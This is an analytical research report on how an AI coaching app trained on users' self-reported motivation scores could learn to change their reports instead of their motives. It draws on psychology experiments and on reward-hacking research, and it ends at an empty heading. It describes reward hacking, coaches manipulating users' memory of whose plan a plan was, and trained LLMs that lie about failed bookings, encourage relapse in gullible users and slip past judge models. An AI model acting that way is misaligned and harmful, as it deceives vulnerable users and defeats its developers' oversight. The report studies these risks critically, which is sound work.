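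In a simpler approach, the then-test, Ruth rates after eight weeks how she was on the first day, using the scale as she now understands it. The gap between this rating and her original one estimates the recalibration. *Internal Invalidity in Pretest-Posttest Self-Report Evaluations* (Howard and colleagues, 1979) describes training after which participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before. In interviews, they said they had come to see how dogmatic they had been at the start.

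But the then-test relies on memory, and people tend to remember a past that fits their beliefs about change. Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, gave some students a study skills course and put others on a waiting list. Students who took the course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. They therefore believed they had improved, although their grades showed no benefit. Eight weeks with an encouraging coach could easily affect Ruth's memory in the same way.

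### Four versions of the coach

The first case is a coach that teaches Ruth the wording of the identified items. Whenever she mentions a walk, it replies that this is a choice she really wants to make. When she sees "choices I really want to make" on the questionnaire, she recognizes the phrase and rates it 7. If nothing else about her has changed, this is a reporting change, and a researcher has a fair chance of catching it. Her ratings will rise on items that share the coach's wording and stay flat on items that word identified reasons differently, if the questionnaire has any.

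It is harder to detect a coach that persuades Ruth that pressure is normal and not worth reporting. The coach tells her that every doctor nags and everybody feels a bit guilty, so these hardly count as reasons. She still goes out because the doctor will ask, but she rates all the controlled reasons two points lower. The measurement model will not detect this if the ratings fall in proportion. The then-test might, because Ruth would now also rate the pressure on her first day at 2, instead of her original 4. But if she assumes that eight weeks of coaching must have helped, she may remember more pressure than there was and rate the first day at 4. The two errors would cancel, and the then-test would wrongly show that the pressure had fallen.

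The distinction is less clear when a coach helps Ruth notice a value she already held. She has long wanted to travel when she retires, and the coach asks whether her walks have anything to do with that. If the wish was already one of her reasons for walking, but she had never put it into words, then only her answers have changed. They are now more accurate, so the coach deserves the reward. If she had never connected the walks with travel, and the connection now gets her out on wet evenings, her motives have changed. A good counsellor may do both with one question. Whether a change is in the motive or in the reporting therefore doesn't show whether the coach did well, and a developer who penalized every reporting change would penalize this coach for making Ruth's answers more accurate.

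Finally, suppose that the coach leads Ruth to believe an assigned goal was her own idea. In week two it proposes a walk before breakfast. In week three it refers to "your plan of walking before breakfast", and by week eight she remembers the plan as her own. She rates the outside reasons lower because she has forgotten that anyone asked her to walk, but she may still be walking mainly because the coach expects it. Internalization does not require this mistake, since a person can fully accept a goal and still know that her doctor suggested it. Psychologists call this confusion self-infiltration and have studied it in the laboratory for three decades.

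### The self-infiltration experiments

Julius Kuhl and Miguel Kazén devised the test in 1994. Each participant played a secretary during a simulated working day, and the experimenter played the boss. From a list of 27 small jobs, such as sharpening pencils and sorting letters, the participant chose nine to do later. The boss assigned nine more, and the last nine were neither chosen nor assigned. After some other activities, the participant took an unexpected memory test, classifying every job as chosen, assigned or left over. Ordinary forgetting can cause some mistakes, so Kuhl and Kazén compared how often participants claimed to have chosen assigned jobs with how often they claimed to have chosen leftover ones. They took a higher rate for assigned jobs as evidence of self-infiltration.

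They found the excess only in people they call state-oriented, who have trouble getting out of a bad mood. Twelve questions measure this disposition. One asks what happens when someone hears that their work has been completely unsatisfactory, and the state-oriented answer is "I feel paralyzed". Action-oriented people, who don't let such news bother them for long, did not make the error more often with assigned jobs. Kazén, Baumann and Kuhl (2003), who recount these results in *Self-Infiltration vs. Self-Compatibility Checking in Dealing with Unattractive Tasks*, distinguish two forms of introjection. In the informed form, a person knows that the goal came from someone else. In the misinformed form, which is self-infiltration, she doesn't. Koole, Schlinkert and colleagues (2018), in *Becoming who you are*, likewise describe self-infiltration as a more covert kind of introjection than self-determination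 theory usually studies. The relative autonomy index would miss it, because people can't report an introjection they aren't aware of.

The 1994 experiment left open whether participants claimed the boss's jobs because they liked them. To address this, Baumann and Kuhl (2003), in *Self-Infiltration*, first asked 63 students to rate the attractiveness of 48 office activities. The students then chose half, and the boss assigned half, so that 12 activities fell into each of four groups: chosen and assigned, only chosen, only assigned, and neither. After a 15-minute questionnaire, the students took the surprise test. Assignment made no significant difference to how often they wrongly claimed to have chosen attractive activities. They wrongly claimed about 36% of these, compared with 15% of the unattractive ones, which Baumann and Kuhl regard as a healthy bias towards identifying with goals one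 likes. Self-infiltration appeared only with unattractive activities, and only among state-oriented students who were sadder than average. These students wrongly claimed 19.2% of the unattractive activities they were only assigned and 9.0% of those neither chosen nor assigned.

In that study, sadness might have resulted from pursuing other people's goals rather than caused the confusion. Baumann and Kuhl therefore ran a second experiment in which 32 people, after the choosing and just before the memory test, watched either a report on children in a Romanian orphanage or Mr. Bean sketches. The orphanage report produced the confusion in state-oriented people, but the comedy didn't.

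Two of the three experiments by Kazén and colleagues varied the setting. In one, 60 students picked simple movements, such as clapping, for an emotional training programme for preschool children, and saw which movements psychologists had recommended. The researchers deliberately gave an unconvincing explanation of the programme to make the task feel pointless. In the other, 46 students did the office simulation, half of them after a monitoring task in which they had to prevent a costly machine failure. The table gives the false claims for unattractive items in all four experiments.

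| Experiment | Condition | State-oriented: assigned / leftover | Action-oriented: assigned / leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and Kuhl, first study | Less sad | 8.4% / 16.7% | 21.2% / 15.7% |
| | Sadder | 19.2% / 9.0% | 11.9% / 17.7% |
| Baumann and Kuhl, second study | Comedy | 22.9% / 30.2% | 21.9% / 22.9% |
| | Orphanage film | 28.1% / 14.6% | 13.5% / 18.8% |
| Kazén and colleagues, psychologists' recommendations | Pointless task | 35.3% / 17.3% | 17.3% / 18.6% |
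| Kazén and colleagues, office with machine task | No pressure | 14.6% / 20.8% | 25.0% / 16.7% |
| | Pressure | 20.5% / 4.5% | 15.9% / 18.2% |

The pattern is consistent but the effect is small. Each student in the first study had six unattractive activities of each sort, so the 13 sad, state-oriented students wrongly claimed about 1.2 assigned activities and 0.5 leftover ones. The students classed as sadder averaged only 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Only eight state-oriented people in the second study saw the orphanage film.

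Much of the effect also comes from the leftover tasks. Among state-oriented people, false claims to assigned tasks were only five points higher after the orphanage film than after the comedy, while false claims to leftover tasks were nearly 16 points lower. The pressure experiment showed the same pattern. Sadness and pressure may therefore have made these people more careful about claiming tasks nobody had mentioned, and this change may have accompanied or even outweighed any greater readiness to adopt the boss's tasks. In the pressure experiment, the overall analysis did not establish that the pattern differed between the pressured and unpressured groups. Kazén and colleagues then analysed each group separately because their hypothesis predicted the effect only under pressure.

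Participants also made the opposite mistake. In Baumann and Kuhl's first study, they attributed to the boss 45% of the activities that only they had chosen, compared with 35% of the leftover activities. Ruth could likewise attribute a plan she made herself to her doctor, which would lower her score.

### Whether self-infiltration has been replicated

The researchers who discovered the effect have reproduced it several times, though not always in the same kinds of people. Baumann, Kuhl and Kazén (2005), in *Left-Hemispheric Activation and Self-Infiltration*, asked 32 students to squeeze a soft ball for a minute before choosing their office tasks, on the theory that squeezing with one hand activates the opposite half of the brain. After squeezing with the right hand, students claimed to have chosen 17.9% of the unattractive tasks they had been assigned and 9.4% of the leftover ones. After squeezing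 with the left hand, they claimed 13.5% and 15.6%. State-oriented and action-oriented students responded alike. The experiment did not measure brain activity, and its timing is hard to reconcile with the earlier work. Squeezing had an effect when it came before the choosing but not when it came just before the memory test, whereas the films had an effect when they came after the choosing.

The most recent study, Thakur and Baumann's *Mindfully missing myself* (2024), bears less directly on this question. They put 108 people through a stressful exercise online and showed them goals that experts had supposedly recommended to suit their personality. Of the recommended goals they had not chosen, participants later claimed to have chosen 46% of those that serve inner needs and 33% of those that don't. Thakur and Baumann did not subtract false claims to leftover goals, so ordinary forgetting could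 account for part of both figures. They were interested in mindfulness, and found that after a five-minute breathing exercise, action-oriented people favoured the goals that serve inner needs but state-oriented people no longer did. In the comparison group, who read a text instead, the two personality types did not differ significantly, even though everyone had been through the stressful exercise.

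Researchers outside this group have used parts of the method. Baumann and Kuhl mention work by Kennon Sheldon and others in which people wrongly claimed intrinsic goals as their own more often than extrinsic ones, but that work does not test who is susceptible to self-infiltration. In *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?*, Lindner, Schain and colleagues (2012) studied a related error, in which people who watch someone perform an action later remember performing it themselves. People made this error less often when the person they watched belonged to an out-group. The study supports the general idea that memory can confuse oneself with others, though it concerns actions, not goals.

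No independent laboratory appears to have published a large, preregistered replication of the office experiment. People do sometimes remember assigned goals as their own, but the claim that sad, state-oriented people are especially prone to it rests on groups of 8 to 25 participants. An hour or so with a pretend boss also differs greatly from two months with an app. The study closest to Ruth's situation, a 1998 one by Fuhrmann and Kuhl that Baumann and Kuhl describe, applied the method to dietary goals such as eating more broccoli. State-oriented people were worse at telling their own goals from the experts' and followed the experts' recommendations more faithfully than their own choices. They were very good at carrying out the recommendations, which they did by punishing themselves. A coach that produced this result would look successful on both the questionnaire and the food diary.

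### Whether describing a motive can create it

Some social psychologists would reject the assumption, made so far in this report, that Ruth has motives and that her answers describe them well or badly. If people work out what they want partly by listening to what they say, a coach that changes Ruth's words may also change her motives.

Daryl Bem argued in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972) that people often learn their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do and the circumstances in which they do it, especially when their inner feelings are weak or ambiguous. *Attitude Inferences from Salient and Relevant Cognitive Content about Behavior* (Salancik and Conway, 1975) tested this with a questionnaire that asked students whether various religious and antireligious behaviours were true of them, and varied only the adverbs. It is easier to agree that one does something "on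 occasion" than "frequently", so the wording led some students to endorse more religious behaviours than other students did. Those students afterwards described themselves as more religious. A coach that keeps asking Ruth whether she ever enjoys her walks could have the same effect.

Chaiken and Baldwin (1981) obtained a similar result with environmental attitudes, in *Affective-Cognitive Consistency and the Effect of Salient Behavioral Information on the Self-Perception of Attitudes*, but only in people whose attitudes were poorly defined to begin with. In a related experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. Bem explained the classic findings by proposing that people infer their attitudes from behaviour they believe they chose freely, and discount behaviour that someone required of them. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance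 Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Participants who wrote such an essay ended up closer to its position than those who wrote a neutral one, but stressing their freedom to refuse made no significant difference. Arguing for a position does seem to shift opinion, though probably not in the way Bem proposed.

In the saying-is-believing effect, people who adjust a message to suit their audience, as Ruth might adjust her answers to please the coach, can come to believe what they said. In *Saying is Believing*, Higgins and Rholes (1978) gave students a description of a man whose behaviour could seem either persistent or stubborn. The students then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They slanted their descriptions to match that person's attitude, and later their own memories and impressions of the man were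 slanted the same way. Students who expected to write a description but never did showed no such effect.

Several later experiments, many by Higgins and his collaborators, have reproduced the effect and found limits to it. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, found that German students adjusted their messages to both Turkish and German audiences, but came to believe what they had said only when the audience was German. People seem to adopt what they say when they trust the audience's view. Whether users trust an AI coach in this way is an open question. The experiments also concern impressions of a stranger, about whom a speaker knows far less than she knows about herself.

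Choice blindness is the effect closest to the coach that credits Ruth with the coach's own ideas. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some of the reasons mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had.

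This effect has the best replication record of the three. The same group has found it with jam, tea and political opinions. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues had people choose again between the same faces, and people whose first choice had been swapped were more likely to pick the face they had rejected. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues altered people's survey answers and still found an effect on their attitudes a week later. In *Misinformation Increases Symptom Reporting* (2011), Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters at Maastricht University raised some of the ratings students had given on a questionnaire about psychological symptoms, then asked the students to explain them. Most didn't notice, and they later rated those symptoms higher. A coach that showed Ruth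 an inflated version of her first answers might get higher ones the next time.

Even if all three effects work on motives as their discoverers' theories imply, the two brackets in the reward formula would still measure different things. They depend on why an answer changed, not on how a motive began, so a motive that began as a borrowed phrase still counts as a motive. The points Ruth gains by repeating that her health matters to her belong to the second bracket unless she comes to believe it and starts going out for that reason. From then on, they belong to the first.

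It is harder to defend the idea that a motive is fully formed and a questionnaire measures it as a thermometer measures temperature. On the first day Ruth had no particular wish to walk, so Bem and Chaiken and Baldwin would expect her to make up an answer on the spot. There may be no exact degree to which she had accepted the goal, in which case r₀(m₈) has no exact value either. But there are still coarser facts, such as whether she would go out if the doctor never asked again.

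The experiments give little support to the idea that a phrase can do that much. Most of them found a change in another answer, such as a rating of one's own religiousness, an impression of a stranger or a symptom score. That could simply be a lasting change in what people report. The repeated choice between faces is closer to behaviour, but it takes the participant no effort, whereas Ruth has to leave the house for half an hour on most days.

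## Why training on the score can favour changed reports

A month or two of conversation can change what people say about their motives, but that alone doesn't explain why training would lead a coach to exploit this. The explanation is an argument about incentives with four premises:

1. The coach's reward depends only on Ruth's answers.
2. The coach can change those answers without changing her motives.
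3. At the margin, meaning for the next bit of effort the coach spends, a point gained by changing the answers directly costs less than a point gained by changing the motives.
4. Training finds the cheaper way of raising the reward.

If all four are true, training will push the coach towards changing Ruth's reports.

### A coach with ten units of effort

Let S be the rise in Ruth's score, made up of motive change M and reporting change R:

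S = M + R

(R stood for the reward in the earlier formulas. Here the reward is S.) Ruth will read only so many messages in eight weeks, so the coach has a limited amount of effort to spend on her, say ten units. Each unit spent helping her work out what she wants from her walks raises M by 0.2, and each unit spent repeating the questionnaire's phrases raises R by 0.5.

Those gains might stay constant, or they might shrink as the phrases lose their effect. In the lower half of the table, reporting gains fall to 0.1 per unit after the first four units.

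| Reporting gains | Units on motives / reporting | M | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.5 | 10 / 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| | 5 / 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| | 0 / 10 | 0 | 5.0 | **5.0** |
| 0.5, then 0.1 after four units | 10 / 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| | 5 / 5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| | 6 / 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | **3.2** |
| | 0 / 10 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With constant gains, each unit of effort that the coach moves from motives to reporting raises the score by 0.3 and reduces the motive change by 0.2. Maximizing S therefore gives a score of 5 and no motive change. The developer, who sees only the last column, would prefer this coach to one that splits its effort evenly.

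When reporting gains diminish, maximizing the score in the same way means putting six units into motives. Ruth's motive gains 1.2, more than the 1.0 it gains under an even split, although most of the rise in her score still comes from reporting. The reward, the coach's abilities and the training are the same in both halves of the table. Only the number of units needed to gain the next reporting point differs, so the conclusion depends on the third premise.

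*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) proves a general version of the constant-gains case. In the paper's model, a student divides her effort between studying and cheating, and the teacher sees only her marks. If she can replace a unit of studying with less than a unit of cheating and lose no marks, no rule that rewards higher marks will get her to study. In Ruth's case, 0.4 units of effort on reporting raise the score as much as one unit on motives. Rewarding higher questionnaire scores would therefore not draw effort into motives, however the developer scaled the reward.

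Their model also includes diminishing returns, but these make further marks harder to earn by either studying or cheating, so cheating keeps its advantage. In the lower half of the table, only reporting has diminishing returns. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give each kind of effort its own diminishing returns. They prove that a trained system puts less effort than it should into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, though it doesn't always abandon them.

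### How well each premise holds

The first premise is true by design. The best objection to it is that the answers depend partly on motives, so rewarding answers indirectly rewards motives. That would make the answers a proxy as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define it in *Correlated Proxies*, a quantity that correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when they trained a system to maximize average speed in a traffic simulator, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under ordinary driving. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control. The objection therefore shows that the questionnaire is a reasonable place to start, but not that it stays informative during training.

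A variant of the objection is that the coach, as a language model, may already tend to be helpful, so its behaviour may not depend on the score alone. Wang and Huang represent this with a number λ between 0 and 1, which measures how much the evaluation influences the system's behaviour relative to the designer's real goal. In Ruth's case, the coach would act as if it were maximizing M + λR. A unit of effort is then worth 0.2 on motives and 0.5λ on reporting, so the coach works only on motives as long as λ is below 0.4. This could well describe a coach early in training, but further training on the score reinforces whatever raised it, so a developer can't count on λ staying low.

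The case for the second premise rests on experiments like those with altered symptom ratings, in which people's later answers moved towards figures they had never given. A sceptic can reply that much of the change in reporting would happen whatever the coach did. If every user relaxes about the questionnaire after eight weeks and this adds two points to each score, all versions of the coach gain the same two points, so the increase does not lead training to favour one version over another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that a proxy which exceeds the true reward by a constant still ranks everything correctly.

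That reply rules out some changes in reporting, such as those from growing familiarity with the form, but not those that depend on how the coach behaves. One version of the coach might tell Ruth that everybody feels a bit guilty, while another might not. Nobody has measured how far a coach can move the relative autonomy index in this way.

The most serious objection to the third premise is that the gains from changing reports run out. The scale has a maximum, and a phrase that Ruth has heard thirty times probably does little on the thirty-first. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who want a favourable decision from an algorithm and can manipulate their data, really improve, or do nothing. They choose by weighing each action's benefits against its downsides. Neither manipulation nor improvement is always the better choice, and the same holds for a coach's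 two routes to a higher score.

Two things suggest that, early in training, it will be easier for the coach to change Ruth's reports than her motive. The coach controls its own words but not Ruth's job, the weather or her knees. Playing down guilt and pressure would also raise her score on the index far more than accepting the goal more fully. Later in training, either change could be easier. The objection shows that reasoning alone can't settle the third premise, and no study has compared how hard the two changes are to produce.

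Which way of raising the score takes less effort also depends on what else the developer measures. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, an hour of cheating adds three marks to a test, an hour of copying adds three marks to the homework, and an hour of studying adds two marks to each. Cheating or copying raises either mark faster than studying does. But gaining two marks on both takes 80 minutes of dishonest effort, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying, compared with an hour of studying. With suitable weights on the two marks, the student does best by studying.

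The fourth premise may be wrong, because training may fail to find the easier route. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons why a system might not act on an incentive, including limited data, too little training, low capacity, and settling on a strategy that no small change improves. All of these could apply to a coach that receives one noisy number per user after eight weeks. The objection holds for a small, brief training run but weakens as the company adds users, because the noise averages out.

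A developer could also deliberately limit how far training changes the system. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a system is guaranteed some improvement in the true reward if it maximizes its proxy minus a suitable penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty can be smaller when the proxy and the true reward were more strongly correlated at the start. Ruth's developer could apply such a penalty, but choosing its size requires knowing how well users' scores track their real motives, which nobody can observe.

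### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimizing a measure can break its connection with the goal. They use "regulator" for the person who relies on the measure, who in Ruth's case is the developer.

| Form | How the connection breaks | A coaching case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for error in it. | The developer tries 50 versions of the coach and keeps the one with the largest rise in scores. It probably owes part of its lead to favourable reporting. |
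| Extremal | Optimization leads into a range where the old relationship doesn't hold. | Studies link scores to behaviour in people with mixed reasons. The coach brings thousands of users close to the maximum of 18, where few people in those studies were. |
| Causal | The regulator acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, without affecting the goal. | Users who call their walks a choice tend to keep walking, so the developer has the coach teach everyone to call them a choice. |
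| Adversarial | An agent with aims of its own responds to the measure. | Rewarded for higher scores, the coach raises them by telling users that pressure from a doctor hardly counts as a reason. |

The causal case corresponds to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which they illustrate with a teacher who changes pupils' marks. They call the adversarial case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to kill because the British offered a reward for dead ones. In both stories, the agent raises the measure in a way the regulator had overlooked. A real coach could show several of the four forms at once.

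The regressional form is the only one simple enough to calculate from a few assumptions. Suppose that the versions of the coach differ by accident in how much they change motives and reporting, and that the developer measures each against the average version. M and R are then centred on zero. Suppose also that they are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that covers this case:

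expected M = S × variance of M / (variance of M + variance of R)

A coach selected at S = 4 has an expected M of 4 × ½ = 2, so half of its advantage probably comes from reporting. If reporting had three times the variance of motives, the expected M would be 1.

Under these assumptions, selecting on the score is disappointing but not harmful. A coach with S = 8 would have an expected M of 4, so the developer should still pick the highest-scoring coach but expect its M to be lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this form to choosing basketball players by height alone and describes it as the easiest of the four to beat.

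The discount fails when M and R are not independent. In the ten-unit example with constant gains, any effort spent on reporting is taken from motives, so M = 2 − 0.4R. The coach with the highest score, 5, has an M of zero, but halving the score would give an estimate of 2.5. The discount suits a developer choosing among coaches that differ by accident, but training can produce a coach that gives up change in motives to get change in reports.

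### Incentives without intent

Training on the score can favour changed reports even if the coach does not intend to deceive anyone. Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this is not a claim about the system's mind or moral status.

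One way to find incentives is to draw a causal diagram and trace the paths from the system's actions to its reward. Here, the coach's messages affect Ruth's answers by two paths. They affect her motives, which affect her answers, and they affect how she reports those motives. The coach therefore has an incentive to influence both her motives and her reporting, but the diagram can't show which incentive is stronger or whether the coach will act on either.

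Suppose the coach that credits Ruth with its own ideas happens to write "your plan" in some training conversations and "the plan I suggested" in others. Users who read "your plan" score slightly higher, so the training procedure makes that wording more likely. After enough rounds, the coach nearly always credits users with its own suggestions. This does not require the model to represent Ruth's memory or work out that she would misremember. On Carroll and colleagues' account, it would be better evidence of intent if the coach found a new wording whenever the old one stopped working.

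A developer who looked only for deceptive plans in the coach's reasoning could therefore miss the problem. The coach has eight weeks with Ruth, and Carroll and colleagues also warn that optimizing over a long period creates more room for manipulation. Their example is a recommender system, which can't addict someone with a single recommendation but might with many.

Removing the incentive altogether would be difficult. One method they discuss is to train the system as if its outputs had no effect on some part of the user's state. But many useful systems are meant to influence their users. They give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. The developer of Ruth's coach would want it to influence her motives but not how she reports them, and would first have to tell the two effects apart.

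### Research on over-optimization

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far training can raise a proxy score before results on the true goal get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it compare pairs of answers written by a language model, then trained smaller proxy models to predict which answer it would score higher. When they optimized the language model's answers against the proxy models, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

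They expressed the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's probabilities have moved from their starting values. When the system produced n answers and the proxy picked the best, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, after which further optimization does harm. Training by reinforcement learning gave a different formula but also a peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the decline came later. A penalty on KL divergence gave no better gold score for the same amount of change, and worked much like stopping early.

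Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. They did not expect their models to be capable of the adversarial form, and they caution that their curves may not hold for systems that are. *The Veto Variable* (2026) suggests that the easiest way for a capable system to raise its proxy may be to influence the people who supply it, but presents this as its own inference, not a finding of Gao and colleagues.

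Gao and colleagues also mention a gap between people's judgements and what people really want, which their experiment could not capture. The experiment measured how well a learned model predicts a judge's verdicts, and the judge was correct by definition. Ruth's answers correspond to the judge's verdicts, so her developer's problem lies in the gap that the experiment left out. The rise and fall of the gold score is therefore only an analogy for what might happen to her motives.

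Later work shows that the curve can take several shapes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers. It recommends hedging, which means relying less on the proxy where a high score is likely to mislead. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarizes an analysis of such methods in which the curve can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. If the coach with constant reporting gains starts from an even split, its curve falls from the start, because every shift that raises its score lowers M. A coach that first learns to remember Ruth's plans might raise both M and R for a while.

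Several theoretical papers connect the effect of optimizing a proxy to how often the proxy makes extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which optimization remains useful because extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors.

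In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a reward that is the sum of true value and error, the same form as S = M + R. If very large errors are rare enough and independent of the true value, training against the reward can raise the true value without limit. If large errors are more common, a system can get an enormous reward and be no more useful than when it started. They note that a bounded reward prevents this outcome. The relative autonomy index is bounded, with a maximum score of 18.

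The bound rules out a runaway score but offers Ruth only limited protection, because the coach with constant gains never scores above 5 and still does nothing for her motives. Kwa and colleagues' optimistic result doesn't cover that coach, which trades away M for its reporting gains, so the two are not independent. Kwa and colleagues also say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

The most recent scaling law, from September 2026, concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the true gain grows roughly as

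√min(log N, K)

where N is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log N, further optimization brings no more real gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Extra data helps slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

Collecting questionnaires from more coached users gives a developer a better estimate of S, but it doesn't help to divide S into M and R. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, more comparisons improve the proxy because each one carries information about the gold score.

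Limiting the optimization is a more promising remedy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a proxy ends in catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that a suitable proxy can improve on the status quo if the system's capabilities are constrained enough. The stakes are much lower for a fitness coach, but a lightly trained one could likewise do some good before further training made it harmful. Gao and colleagues could tell where to stop because they had the gold score, but Ruth's developer has only S, which may keep rising after M has begun to fall.

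## Evidence from language models trained on what users say

The closest evidence on how a coach rewarded for internalization would behave comes from language models trained on users' approval, and from motivational interviewing.

### Training on approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported the first close test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training, to earn a thumbs up from simulated users. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users and rated the replies, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini did the rating.

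In each round of training, the model answered a batch of opening messages, and the simulated users rated the conversations. A procedure called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round, and the rounds continued until user satisfaction stopped rising. New behaviour came only from random variation in the model's own replies.

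| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a strong urge, for instance to take drugs or steal, and likes replies that support it. | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
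| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion. | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well except in some of its advice on harmful actions. Within a few rounds of training, it was giving the harmful replies in the table, and they grew more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way. These results support the last premise of the incentive argument, that training finds the easier way to raise the reward. It did so here even with a crude search and despite earlier safety training. The results are much weaker evidence for the other premises, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users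 reward bad replies.

That assumption is least plausible for therapy talk, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth than encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into a group who rewarded harmful replies and a group who didn't. Background descriptions hinted that users in the first group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that users in the second made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

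Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. In one, the researchers added standard safety examples to every round of training. This improved the model's scores on public tests for toxic and over-agreeable replies, but it did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data. A developer who relied on such tests would have underestimated the problem.

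In the other, GPT-4o-mini acted as a judge and removed harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie about a failed booking, but the model learned to suggest that the user might not want to travel, for example because of the weather. The judge was less likely to catch this.

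### What carries over to internalization scores

Like these models, Ruth's coach would get its reward from the person it was talking to. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about paid raters, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share, but after eight weeks of conversation, a coach could adapt to Ruth in particular. The users most at risk might be those who readily mistake an assigned goal for their own, or who hate to disappoint anyone.

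This would barely show in the average score. Suppose 200 of a coach's 10,000 users are easily led, and the coach adds ten points to each of their scores by changing how they answer. The average rises by only 0.2 points. But the coach's extra reward from each of those users is large, so training would reinforce whatever it did with them.

A judge model would probably struggle to detect such a coach, because telling Ruth that everybody feels a bit guilty sounds kind and is less obviously wrong than encouraging someone to steal. Reading the coach's reasoning might not help either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its thoughts before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

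Other parts of the experiment are less comparable to Ruth's case. A thumbs up rates a reply immediately, while Ruth's score describes her own reasons and arrives after eight weeks. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. A coach trained with similar methods but rewarded once every eight weeks might learn very little, good or bad.

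The questionnaire also penalizes dependence on the coach's praise, a harm that a thumbs up can reward. If Ruth came to rely on that praise, she might honestly report that she walks because the app expects it, and her score would fall. This protection works only while she notices the dependence and reports it.

### Approval from real users

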